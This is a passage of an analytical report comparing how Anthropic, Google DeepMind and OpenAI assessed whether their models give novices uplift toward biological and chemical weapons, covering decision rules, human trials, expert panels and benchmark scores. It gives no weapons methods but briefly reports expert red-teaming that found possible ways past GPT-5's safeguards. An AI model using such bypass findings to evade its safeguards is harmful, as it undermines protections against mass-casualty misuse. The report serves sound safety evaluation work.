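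OpenAI's argument about small steps also applies to these rules. Suppose a company releases a series of models with uplifts of 3.6, 4.0, 4.4, 4.8, 5.2 and so on. Each estimate is correct but has a margin of error of 1 in either direction. The fifth model is the first to exceed the threshold of 5. Under the rule-out test, the company adds safeguards from the second model onwards, three releases early. Under the rule-in test, it adds them only at the eighth model, whose uplift is 6.4, after releasing three models above the threshold without them. Each increase of 0.4 is smaller than the margin of error, so a company that looked only at the latest improvement might never notice that its models had crossed the threshold.

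### Where the upper bound comes from

The rule-out test depends on the upper bound, which is the hardest number to get from testing. A test shows what a model did for the people who ran it, but someone else might get more out of the same model with better prompts, extra tools or further training. OpenAI therefore treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on real-world capability, and says it takes this uncertainty into account.

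Confidence intervals cover only part of the uncertainty in a test result. In the system card for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI gives 95% confidence intervals for its results, but warns that they capture only the chance variation between repeated attempts at the same problems. They do not fully reflect how the result might differ with another set of problems, and can be too narrow when a test is small. They also cannot measure how well the test represents the work of building a weapon. A developer could know that a model's score lies between 48% and 52% and still have little idea how much the model would help a novice build one.

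The upper bound on a model's capability must come partly from an argument about what the tests missed. Anthropic has researchers try to extract as much capability as an attacker could, then forecasts improvements. Google DeepMind adds a safety margin, and OpenAI relies on the judgement of its advisory group. Given identical scores, the three could reasonably arrive at different upper bounds. A company that searched harder for gaps in its own evidence might end up with the widest range, which would make its verdict look more alarming.

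### Precaution as a defence

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, and Boaz Barak of OpenAI have defended the precautionary verdicts, arguing that precaution is the purpose of such rules. A company that waited for proof might get it only after someone had used the model in an attack.

A simple calculation shows why it can be right to add safeguards to a model that is probably below the threshold. Let *p* be the probability that the model is above the threshold, *D* the expected damage from releasing an above-threshold model without safeguards, and *C* the cost of the safeguards. If the safeguards would prevent the damage, they are worth having whenever *p* × *D* is greater than *C*. If the damage is 100 times the cost, that is true for any probability above 1%, so a company that thinks there is a 5% chance that its model is above the threshold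 should add them.

Anthropic expected its new ASL-3 classifiers to moderately increase the computing needed to run the model and to block some legitimate requests by mistake. It later judged the overall burden of ASL-3 to be reasonable. Wrongly blocking a few biology questions is well worth it to avoid even a modest chance of a mass-casualty attack.

This is a good defence of the decisions, but it does not make the verdicts comparable. A company with a cut-off of 1% adds the same safeguards at a probability of 2% as at 90%, so their use shows only that the probability was above 1%. A stronger case for precaution lowers the cut-off, which makes the verdict less informative about the model.

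The cut-off also varies with the company's circumstances. Suppose a second company has the same evidence and agrees that the probability is 5%, but its safeguards would cost ten times as much because it has not yet built them. Its cut-off is 10%, so it does not act. The two companies give different verdicts even though they agree about the model. A company may also have reasons to act early that are unrelated to the probability. Anthropic wanted to practise running ASL-3 protections before it needed them, which would have been useful even if Opus 4 had turned out to be well below CBRN-3.

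### What became of the provisional verdicts

Anthropic promised to keep evaluating Opus 4's CBRN capabilities, but it did not report a final finding on the model when it reviewed its policy in February 2026. It wrote that some models had clearly approached the thresholds, but that it had been substantially uncertain whether they had definitively passed them and had applied the relevant safeguards as a precaution. The review does not name Opus 4, but it suggests that Anthropic never determined whether the model had passed the threshold. Anthropic had activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and had been improving them since.

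Anthropic had less and less reason to do so. It had already built the protections, and later models were likely to need them too. Clearing Opus 4 would have let the company relax the safeguards on an ageing model, but the more pressing question for each new model was whether it needed the next Standard up.

OpenAI also applied its provisional High verdict to its next model. Three weeks after ChatGPT agent launched, the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced the verdict on gpt-5-thinking with the words "Similarly to ChatGPT agent" and repeated that there was no definitive evidence. Gpt-5-thinking was a different kind of product, the successor to the o3 model, and the repeated wording does not show whether OpenAI had become more or less sure in between.

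OpenAI's framework makes it easy to carry a verdict over to later models. OpenAI applies the framework to new deployments that could plausibly reach a threshold and whose risks an existing safeguards report does not already address, and it expects most deployments to need few new safeguards. Once it had built protections for one High model, it could extend the label and the protections to later models without determining whether any of them was above the threshold. Successive High verdicts on OpenAI models may therefore all stem from a single precautionary decision in July 2025, and the number of verdicts would not be further evidence for that decision.

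Google DeepMind did settle its open verdict, reporting in November 2025 that further analysis had confirmed that Deep Think had not reached the CCL. It gave this result in one sentence of its summary and did not specify there whether it had used the February or the September wording of the threshold. By this account, it would have been wrong to treat the August warning as proof that Google had reached the same level as its rivals.

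The same report concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had reached neither the CCL for CBRN nor the alert threshold. Google DeepMind found that the model's information was accurate and occasionally actionable, but generally not new or complete enough to significantly help people with low to medium resources. Experts who compared the model with web searches found that in biology, chemistry and radiology it mainly saved time by bringing together public information. Its answers on nuclear topics were mostly accurate and usable, but added little to what was already on the web.

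Outside testers reached similar conclusions. In biology and chemistry, they thought the model might save time for technically trained users, but it gave less trained people minimal help and sometimes made things worse for them. Other testers rated its potential for radiological and nuclear misuse as "moderate", the second of four grades, and judged its answers too incomplete to provide significant uplift. Google DeepMind based its decision on full tests of an earlier, similar version of the model and ran only limited extra tests on the final one.

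Gemini 3 Pro did better than Deep Think on one set of biology tests, and the difference on another set, which covers virology troubleshooting, was not statistically significant. These results do not suggest that the newer model was less capable, even though Deep Think had triggered the CBRN alert in August and Gemini 3 Pro did not.

Google DeepMind had changed its framework to assess the additional real-world harm it expected more directly, having previously focused mainly on capability in isolation. It considered the new method better calibrated, which may be right, but a model that falls below an alert threshold under the new method can be at least as capable as one that exceeded it under the old. Google DeepMind also kept its CBRN safeguards on Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution, so their presence did not mean the model had reached an alert threshold.

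### The decision rules in 2026

By early 2026 Anthropic had concluded that its rule-out test was not informative enough. In its account of version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models now passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them was not enough to argue strongly that the risk was high. In the notation above, the threshold lay between *L* and *H*.

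Slower studies had not resolved the problem. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such a study was finished. A company may therefore reduce its uncertainty about a model it has already replaced while still being very uncertain about the one it is about to release.

Anthropic still added safeguards to its own models, since uncertainty was enough to require them. But the uncertainty weakened another purpose of the thresholds, which Anthropic had hoped would provide evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act. A government asked to regulate an entire industry may want evidence that a model is dangerous, and "we cannot show that it is safe" is a much weaker argument. Anthropic also expected the safeguards for higher levels to be very difficult, perhaps impossible, for one company to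 implement alone. A rule that requires them whenever the evidence is unclear is therefore much harder to follow at those levels.

Version 3.0 therefore relies less on whether a model is above or below a threshold. Every three to six months, Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports, which describe its models' capabilities, the ways people might misuse them and the safeguards in place, and assess the overall risk. Outside experts must review these reports in some circumstances, although Anthropic said its models at the time did not yet require this. Anthropic also separated the safeguards it plans to adopt whatever others do from a more ambitious set it recommends for the whole industry.

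The new policy still has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for AI research, and in April Anthropic issued version 3.1 partly to define the AI research threshold more clearly. But anyone comparing Anthropic's models with another company's now has to work from an argument about overall risk, which depends on safeguards as well as capability. A more capable model with stronger safeguards could have the same overall risk as a less capable model with weaker ones.

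Google DeepMind instead added a threshold. Its September 2025 framework had tightened the CCL definitions to identify the threats that need the most rigorous governance (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). On 17 April 2026, the company added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) in some domains to identify less extreme risks sooner. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the TCL for CBRN is almost the same as the CCL but concerns "significant" rather than "severe" harm. A model that reaches this TCL undergoes a risk assessment and receives safeguards proportionate to the lower level of harm.

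A TCL marks an ability that Google DeepMind already considers risky, unlike an alert threshold, which the company has also kept. If the TCL in the invented example is at an uplift of 1.5, the original model, with its range of 2 to 6, is definitely above the TCL and possibly above the CCL. This is more informative than "cannot rule out" because it includes one positive finding about what the model can do.

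Google DeepMind's new level would be more informative if its position were clear. A commentator at the research organisation GovAI points out that the company does not explain how significant harm differs from severe harm in practice. The commentator also criticises the framework's new governance section for not specifying who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree.

Adding the TCL also makes it harder to compare Google DeepMind's thresholds with the other companies'. When the CCL was its only threshold for CBRN weapons, it was the obvious counterpart to CBRN-3 and High. But CBRN-3 states no minimum level of harm, so a model that could help a novice make a weapon capable of killing dozens of people might meet CBRN-3 and reach the TCL but not the CCL. The same model might not count as High, because OpenAI's framework ties its High thresholds to severe harm, and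 its figure for severe harm is far higher than dozens of deaths.

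## Human trials and expert panels in biology

The most direct way to measure novice uplift is to give some novices the model, give others only a web browser, and compare their results. Of the three developers, only Anthropic based its 2025 verdict partly on such a comparison, using models without safeguards. Google DeepMind asked experts to estimate the effect. OpenAI also consulted experts and tested novices, but it left its product's safeguards on during the novice tests. In February 2026, researchers at Active Site, a group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, published a laboratory trial that used models from all three companies. They found much less uplift than Anthropic had found in its paper-based trial.

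### Anthropic's planning trial

Anthropic recruited outside participants through two contracting firms, in groups of 8 to 10. Participants had up to two days to draft a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group used only basic internet resources, while the other groups could also use Claude Opus 4 or Claude Sonnet 4 without safeguards. Nobody gave the participants hints about how to use the tools. Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric that covered the main steps an attacker would have to get right.

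Anthropic calculates uplift by dividing the average score with Claude by the average score without it. According to its threat analysis, an uplift of 2.8 or less keeps the risk at an acceptable level, and an uplift of 5 or more adds significant risk.

| Group | Average score | Uplift | Crude range of uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 | 0.8 to 4.4 |
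| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 | 1.3 to 6.3 |

This report calculated the last column from Anthropic's scores. The lower bound is the low end of each model's score divided by the high end of the control score, and the upper bound is the high end of the model's score divided by the low end of the control score. For Opus 4, these are 50 divided by 38 and 76 divided by 12. The bounds are crude because reaching either one would require both averages to be wrong by the full printed margin, in opposite directions.

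A tighter range depends on what the margins mean, which Anthropic does not specify. If they are standard deviations among about nine people, a conventional 95% range for Opus 4's uplift runs from roughly 1.8 to 3.6. If they are 95% confidence intervals for the averages, it runs from roughly 1.4 to 4.4, and both ranges include 2.8.

Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 was below 2.8, the limit for acceptable risk, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule out that the model needed ASL-3 protections. That caution is reasonable with groups this small. If one of ten people in the control group had scored 25 points lower, the control average would have been 22.5% and the uplift would have been 2.8.

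Anthropic cleared Sonnet 4 at an uplift of 1.70 but did not clear Opus 4 at 2.53, which is below 2.8, so 2.8 did not work as a cut-off. The working limit was somewhere between 1.70 and 2.53, and other evidence contributed to both decisions. Sonnet 4's crude range also includes 2.8. Anthropic tested an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released one, so 1.70 may be too low. It planned further analysis but did not expect it to change the verdict. The older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had an uplift of 1.53 when Deloitte applied its updated rubric.

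No model could have reached the upper mark in this trial, because a perfect plan scores 100%, only 4 times the control group's 25%. Anthropic also gave the upper mark as a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that is the difference between the two scores, the highest possible value was 0.75. Both versions of the mark would fit a control group that averaged 20% and a model group that wrote perfect plans. Anthropic could have used the trial to clear a model, but not to show that it posed significant added risk.

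The scores also measure how much of a plan was right, not whether it would work. Every participant's plan had critical failures, with or without Claude. If each of those failures would have ruined the plan, nobody in any group produced a workable one, and the uplift ratio for workable plans is undefined because both counts are zero.

Anthropic's September post *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) adds that people using the Claude 4 models made substantially fewer critical failures than the control group. The reduction matters because a determined attacker with more than two days might find and fix the few that remained. Anthropic contrasted its result with a similar 2023 experiment, which found no significant difference between plans made with and without a language model. It took the contrast as a sign that models had improved, but acknowledged that written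 plans are an imperfect stand-in for a real attack.

### Expert judgement at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Deloitte also provided the main expert opinion on Opus 4. Over three days, staff with biosecurity experience questioned the standard and helpful-only versions of the Claude 4 models in long conversations. Anthropic set no pass mark but asked for a report on whether releasing each model without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk. The testers reported substantially increased risk from Opus 4 in certain parts of acquiring a weapon. They saw some improvement in Sonnet 4 over earlier models, but not enough to increase harm. Both models made critical errors that would have stopped many real attackers.

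These findings agree with the planning trial but are not fully independent of it. Deloitte both graded the plans and ran the red-teaming, so any error in its view of which steps matter and which mistakes are fatal would skew both results in the same direction.

Anthropic also had a specialist in bioengineering and biosecurity spend two days testing whether Opus 4 could help experts develop novel threats. The specialist found some uplift in at least one place, but no overall improvement over a helpful-only version of Sonnet 3.7. Opus 4 was thus a clear improvement for the novices in the planning trial but hardly one for an expert.

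Google DeepMind relied more on experts. For Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, it assembled a panel of 8 internal and 7 external specialists, who worked through specific attack scenarios and considered everything an actor with few resources would need. It asked them how much more likely a motivated attacker would be to succeed with the model, and how much time the model would save. The experts disagreed about an attacker's chances without the model, but estimated that the model provided substantial uplift over web search in some parts of the process. Google DeepMind did not publish the estimates, but it names this assessment, together with the model's general capabilities, as the main reason for its CBRN alert.

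A panel can consider parts of an attack that no one could ethically ask volunteers to carry out. But its answers are forecasts, and disagreement about an attacker's chance of success without the model has a large effect on them. Suppose two experts agree that a model adds 2 percentage points to that chance. An expert who puts the original chance at 1% would calculate a threefold uplift, while one who puts it at 10% would calculate an uplift of 1.2 times.

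Google DeepMind also chose the scenarios partly because its regular tests had already shown early signs of concern in those areas. That is a sensible way to look for danger, but the panel therefore looked where uplift was most likely, so its finding is a better guide to the model's worst behaviour than to its average behaviour.

The outside groups that tested Deep Think were more reserved. In interim results, they reported that the model handled complex questions well and sometimes gave specific, usable technical help. It also occasionally made errors that only an expert would notice, which is a serious limitation for a novice. The company's specialists, who graded answers to open-ended questions, likewise found that the model did not consistently help with every key step.

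Both Deloitte and Google DeepMind's panel found substantial effects in parts of the process. The effect on the whole process depends on the other parts. Suppose an attack has five steps and a novice has a 50% chance of managing each, which gives an overall chance of about 3%. A model that raises the chance to 80% on two of the steps raises the overall chance to 8%, an uplift of about 2.6 times. Now suppose the novice has only a 1% chance on one of the other three steps. The same model then raises the overall chance from 0.06% to 0.16%. The uplift is the same, but the attack is still very unlikely to succeed. Such a model might count as significant help under CBRN-3, but it would hardly *enable* a novice, as High requires.

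### OpenAI's experts and novices

OpenAI's assessment of what ChatGPT agent could do in biology included evidence from three groups of experts. OpenAI gave seven specialists a helpful-only version for three to five hours each and then surveyed them. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 on a scale from 1 to 10. It did best at answering questions, where they placed it close to a subject expert, and less well at carrying out tasks with software, partly because of technical faults. They thought the real threat would come from a resourceful, persistent novice.

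Eight staff members of SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested the helpful-only version too. They found it about as good as OpenAI's earlier model o3 on most tasks, but better on those that required finding and combining several sources. Two of SecureBio's virologists spent about ten hours trying to get dangerous help from it. They concluded that the agent could handle longer, more complicated requests in a single conversation and was better at finding obscure publications. Experts from Signature Science, a research contractor, assessed how much it helped with designing new threats, which is relevant to OpenAI's Critical threshold. They found no significant uplift over existing resources.

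None of these people was a novice. The seven specialists gave their *perception* of how much the agent would help various kinds of user, so their evidence is similar to that of Google DeepMind's panel.

OpenAI did run a controlled comparison with novices, but it reports the results under safeguard testing. After a trial run with experienced testers who had no biosafety background, it recruited contractors trained in scientific and technical fields other than biology. Participants had at least a day to get used to the agent, then took two 60-minute quizzes about creating biological threats, one with search engines but no language model and the other with ChatGPT agent. On one quiz, the average score was 44.7% with search alone and 50.5% with the agent. On the other, the averages were 37.8% and 36.9%.

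OpenAI tested whether the agent's effect on these scores was larger than 0.6 standard deviations, which it counts as a large effect. It describes the results as "non-significant", with p-values of 0.95 and 0.99. The tests did not check whether there was any smaller difference between the groups. A non-significant result often means only that the data are too weak to decide, but p-values this close to 1 are evidence against a large effect. A test of whether the effect was smaller than 0.6 standard deviations would give p-values of about 0.05 and 0.01.

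The quiz results do not rule out a smaller effect. A rough calculation from the printed confidence intervals puts the gain at about a quarter of a standard deviation on the first quiz and about zero on the other. OpenAI nevertheless writes in its discussion of remaining risks that the novices "were unable to gain significant uplift". The test did not establish this, unless "significant" means "large".

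The greater limitation is that the novices used a pre-release version of the ordinary web interface. OpenAI describes this interface, for a related test, as having the model's safety training and early versions of the filters around it. If the agent refused a question, the novice couldn't use what the model knew. A low uplift could therefore mean that the model had little to offer or that the safeguards worked. OpenAI reasonably used the result to argue that the safeguards were adequate, but it is weak evidence about whether the underlying model had reached High.

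OpenAI described no new novice trial or survey of experts on uplift for GPT-5. It assessed the model's biological capability through automated tests and an evaluation by SecureBio, whose testers found the helpful-only version broadly similar to o3. OpenAI wrote that the model remained "on the cusp" of High and that it was applying the label mainly to be ready for later updates. That reason for preparing safeguards does not depend on any new finding about what people can do with the model.

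Experts spent a good deal of time on GPT-5, mostly testing its safeguards. In blind comparisons, people with or working towards doctorates judged its answers safer than o3's 60% of the time. In another exercise, 19 people with biology doctorates spent about 380 hours looking for ways past the safeguards and reported 46 possible ones. OpenAI considered the information in three of the reports practically useful for weapons development, and it says its monitoring system would have blocked those three. Neither exercise measured how far a novice could get with the model if it had no safeguards.

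The table compares the conditions under which each company collected its evidence.

| Evidence | Who used the model | Safeguards | What they produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, planning trial | Novices, 8 to 10 per group | Off | Plans, over up to two days |
| Anthropic, red-teaming | Deloitte staff | Both on and off | A report, after three days |
| Google DeepMind, panel | 15 experts | Without the new mitigations | Estimates of success and time saved |
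| OpenAI, expert sessions | 7 experts | Off | Ratings, after 3 to 5 hours |
| OpenAI, quizzes | Novices, 33 to 48 per group | On | Answers, in 60 minutes |

The two novice studies look the most alike, but their results differ widely. Anthropic measured an uplift of 2.53 for Opus 4, while OpenAI measured 1.13 and 0.98 for ChatGPT agent on its two quizzes. These results don't show that Opus 4 was more dangerous, because Anthropic's participants had far more time and an unrestricted model. They also had more room to improve, since Anthropic's control group averaged 25% and OpenAI's averaged 38% and 45%.

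### A laboratory trial with all three companies' models

Someone who can write a plan or answer a quiz may still be unable to make an experiment work. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it did not know how uplift on its tests would translate into the real world, or how much practical laboratory skill matters compared with theory. In 2024 it had run a laboratory pilot with eight participants and fairly basic procedures. Anthropic reported no evidence of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet. The pilot was too small and too easy to settle much. Anthropic then co-sponsored a larger study through the Frontier Model Forum, together with the non-profit Sentinel Bio.

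That study appears to be *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which had the same two funders and a third, the Packard Foundation. An LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI behind Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. The researchers recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone, with chatbots and AI-written search summaries blocked.

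The participants then worked in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They attempted five harmless tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Three of the tasks formed the core of that process: growing cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Participants received safety training, four hours of practice with language models, and a goal for each task, but no instructions for reaching it. They had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

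At the start, the models included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 series, and OpenAI's o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.5. The researchers added GPT-5 on day 28 of 39 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. They had the companies' safety classifiers switched off, but this does not by itself remove the refusals a model learns in training.

In the language model group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The researchers had expected much higher rates and a large advantage for the language model group, as had the subject experts and experienced forecasters in a companion survey.

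| Completed the core sequence | Internet only | With language models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.15 |
| Predicted by experts and forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% | 2.25 |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

The observed ratio is very uncertain because there were so few successes. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. If access to the models had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

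Hong and colleagues therefore also pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that allows for differences in task difficulty and personal skill. They estimated that language models make a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind (95% range 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 85% chance that the models help at all. They chose this method after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned in advance.

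The models helped most with growing cells, a task in which 68.8% of people with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. The difference just missed statistical significance, but it became significant when the researchers counted only people who had attended nearly every session. The language-model group also finished the task about six days sooner. In DNA assembly, by contrast, the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. Participants with language models submitted their first requests for materials faster but were no more likely to request the right ones.

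The gains were more consistent on intermediate steps than on finished work. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the language-model group did better at 21 of them. This helps reconcile the trial with Anthropic's, where the rubric gave partial credit for a plan and so also measured partial progress. People with language models did better on both measures. Neither study found an advantage on finished work. Everyone who wrote a plan in Anthropic's trial made critical failures, and almost nobody in the laboratory trial completed the sequence.

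Novices may also be poor at getting help from a model. They cannot always recognise a wrong answer or think of the right follow-up question. In the laboratory trial, 40% of participants with access to language models never uploaded a picture of their work, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Participants who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. The researchers suggest that better training in using the models might have produced more uplift.

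### What the trial means for the three verdicts

The laboratory results came out after all the 2025 verdicts, so no company could have used them. They are evidence against the idea that mid-2025 models had made typical novices capable of difficult virology, but none of the companies had claimed this, so the results are compatible with all three verdicts.

Anthropic's thresholds offer a rough way to judge the size of the effect. The pooled estimate of 1.4 is well under 2.8, and even the top of its range, 2.62, is within what Anthropic considers acceptable. The comparison is less of a stretch than it may seem, because Anthropic derived its thresholds from an analysis of real-world risk and applied similar ones to written plans as a conservative choice. On these figures alone, one could argue that Opus 4 did not need the ASL-3 Standard.

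The main objection is that the laboratory trial omitted much of what an attacker would have to do. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they practised the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. Anthropic had measured its uplift in planning and acquisition. If a model made a workable plan 2.5 times as likely and successful laboratory work 1.4 times as likely, the combined uplift would be 3.5, above the mark for acceptable risk. This is only an illustration, because Anthropic's 2.53 is a ratio of scores, not of success rates, but it shows how a modest laboratory result can be consistent with a worrying overall one.

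The trial also differed in the time it allowed. Participants had about 156 hours in the laboratory over eight weeks and were forbidden to study at home, while CBRN-3 assumes an attacker with funding and up to a year, and OpenAI's experts worried most about novices who persist. The language-model group got further through the steps, but the trial was too short to show whether they would complete more work over a longer period or just reach the hardest step sooner and get stuck there.

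The specialists and forecasters in the companion survey overestimated how many people would finish the trial's tasks. They predicted nearly twice the actual number with the internet alone and about five times the actual number with language models. The ratio between the two predictions, 2.25, is still inside the trial's confidence interval, so the trial does not prove them wrong about uplift. They were also judging harmless tasks, and they were not Google DeepMind's panel. But if experts can misjudge novices this badly in a setting they know well, a company has reason to be careful about basing an alert mainly on such estimates, which can justify a warning but not a final finding.

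The trial's most important limitation for comparing companies is that it cannot rank their models. Participants could switch freely between Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT or use several at once, and the researchers compared everyone who had access with everyone who did not. Even separate results for each model would have been hard to interpret, because people chose which ones to use. The list of models also does not include Deep Think or ChatGPT agent, which prompted two of the verdicts. To test whether the verdicts marked the same capability, researchers would have to randomly assign each novice to one company's model, and they would need far more than 153 people to have a good chance of detecting differences between the models.

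Staff from all three companies helped design and run the study. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the companies, helped pay for it and had one seat on the advisory board that authorised publication. However, the funders had no authority over the design, and the researchers registered their main comparison in advance and kept the assessors blind.

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate or assuming it will last. They point out that newer tools built for biology make far fewer errors in analysing genetic sequences, the kind of error that held participants back in DNA assembly.

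## Automated biology tests and models with similar scores

Human trials are slow, so developers do much of their testing with fixed sets of questions and tasks that they can give every new model. All three companies used such tests in 2025, and some of the questions came from the same sources. Of the published evidence, these scores are the most likely to place the models on a common scale. The closest match is between two OpenAI models, o3 and gpt-5-thinking, which scored almost the same on a virology test but received different verdicts.

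### What a score can show

Google DeepMind describes the information in its multiple-choice questions as "necessary, but not sufficient" for causing severe harm. A model that cannot answer the questions is less likely to be dangerous, but even one that can may be of little use to a novice, who also needs materials, practical skill and the judgement to spot a wrong answer. In the 2026 laboratory trial, for example, novices with access to o3 and Claude Opus 4, which had both beaten expert virologists on a written test, completed the core sequence no more often than the control group.

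Failing a knowledge test can be much stronger evidence about a model than passing it, as some invented figures show. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model could enable a novice to make a biological weapon. Of the models that could, 95% would pass the test, but so would 60% of those that could not. If the new model fails, the chance drops to 3%, but if it passes, the chance rises only to 28%. Once nearly every new model passes, whether or not it is dangerous, the developer learns almost nothing from a pass.

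A low score is reassuring only if the testers got the model to do its best. SecureBio, which wrote many of these tests, found that gpt-5-thinking with its safeguards on refused every prompt in the longer tasks, so those runs didn't show what it could do. Developers use helpful-only versions to avoid this, but these can be weaker than the ordinary ones. OpenAI reports that on SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the helpful-only gpt-5-thinking scored 42.9% and the ordinary version 53.7%, while the two versions of o3 scored 46.0% and 58.3%. Anthropic also found that its final models did better on one virology task than the helpful-only ones. Someone who got past an ordinary model's safeguards might therefore have a more capable assistant than the helpful-only version the developer tested.

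The main practical reason the developers rely on automated tests is that they can repeat them. OpenAI ran them throughout the training of o3, and Anthropic ran them on several versions of each Claude 4 model. Anthropic also considers a whole weapons project too complex to assess at once, so it tests separate skills and combines the results.

In June 2025, Ho and Berg reviewed the companies' biological risk tests for the research organisation Epoch AI in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* They point out that benchmarks, which are automatically graded question sets, are the only tests that allow easy numerical comparison over time and between companies. By their count, benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

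### Who set a cut-off

Anthropic set a cut-off for each of the automated tests it used to decide whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections. It published the cut-offs in the same document as the scores, so readers of that document have to trust that Anthropic chose the cut-offs before it saw the scores. It withholds some other thresholds and results because it considers them sensitive.

| Test | Anthropic's cut-off | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
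|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form virology, task 1 | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 83% | 55% |
| Long-form virology, task 2 | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Expert average, 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Weapons knowledge questions | Expert level on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| LAB-Bench, four parts | Human level on all four | Reached on three | Close on three |
| DNA design and screening | A working design that passes several screening methods | Not reached | Not reached |

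In the long-form tasks, a model with software tools works through a multi-step virology project, including its laboratory protocols. Opus 4 passed the rule-in threshold on one task and scored in the middle zone, where Anthropic requires further evaluation, on the other. Sonnet 4 scored in the middle zone on both. Anthropic commented that Sonnet 4 remained below the rule-in threshold, but the aim for that model was to rule the danger out, which required a score below 50%, and it scored above that. The automated tests alone did not clear Sonnet 4, so Anthropic also needed the planning trial and the expert testing, in which Sonnet 4 did clearly worse than Opus 4.

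Anthropic gave the models five attempts at these tasks. It reports the best score for the first task and counts a success on any attempt for the second. If every item in the second task were equally hard and the attempts independent, Opus 4's 72% would correspond to about 22% on a single attempt, and Sonnet 4's 63.5% to about 18%.

Counting the best of five attempts is a cautious way to rule out a danger, since an attacker can also try again, but a novice may not know which answer is right. On a different test, of creative biology, Opus 4 averaged 0.45 and reached 0.81 when Anthropic took the best of 30 attempts. Anthropic considered the average more faithful because an attacker could not check the answers.

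The other rows show little difference between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. The two models tied on the weapons knowledge questions, one question behind the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, although Anthropic regards the human grading as unreliable. The first virology task was the only test where they fell on opposite sides of a cut-off.

OpenAI compared its models with human experts but mostly did not say what would follow if a model beat them. It ran four automated tests on ChatGPT agent and added a fifth for GPT-5.

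| Test | Human comparison | ChatGPT agent | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on biological risk | None given | Above 20% at each of five stages | Able to combine information at all five stages |
| Virology troubleshooting | 40% in July, 22.1% in August | Above 40%, but no better than earlier models | Above 22.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | Median expert 42%, consensus 54% | Highest score, but below both | Below both |
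| Tacit knowledge | 80th-percentile expert 63%, consensus 80% | Between the two | Between the two |
| TroubleshootingBench | 80th-percentile expert 36.4% | Not used | One point above o3 |

OpenAI calls only the TroubleshootingBench comparison in these results an "indicative threshold". For the other comparisons, readers can see whether a model beat the experts, but not whether doing so should have changed the verdict.

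Web access also makes scores harder to interpret, because a model may find the answer online instead of working it out. In April, OpenAI reported that a helpful-only o3 with browsing scored 43% on ProtocolQA, just above the median expert. In July, OpenAI reported a lower score for o3, below the median, because it had done more to remove contaminated results.

Google DeepMind did not publish the scores or grades that would trigger an alert in its CBRN tests. It used multiple-choice questions from three outside benchmarks: an early version of the Virology Capabilities Test, parts of LAB-Bench, and the biology and chemistry sections of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. Specialists also graded answers to open-ended questions on biological, radiological and nuclear topics for qualities such as accuracy and completeness.

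All three companies used ProtocolQA, a part of LAB-Bench about finding errors in laboratory procedures. Claude Opus 4 reached or exceeded the human baseline on it, while every OpenAI model scored below the experts. Anthropic kept the multiple-choice format, but OpenAI rewrote 108 of the questions to require written answers, which made them harder, so these results do not show that Claude was better at the task.

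### One virology test in several versions

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which Götting and colleagues published in 2025, is the best candidate for a common scale. It consists of practical questions about laboratory virology, many with images. SecureBio designed it to cover methods with both legitimate and harmful uses and excluded overtly hazardous material. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

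The developers used the test in different ways.

| Model tested | Format | Comparison or cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Select every correct answer, after ten worked examples | Cut-off at the expert average, 22.1% |
| o3 and ChatGPT agent | Select one answer | Human average, 40% |
| gpt-5-thinking | Select every correct answer | Expert baseline, 22.1% |
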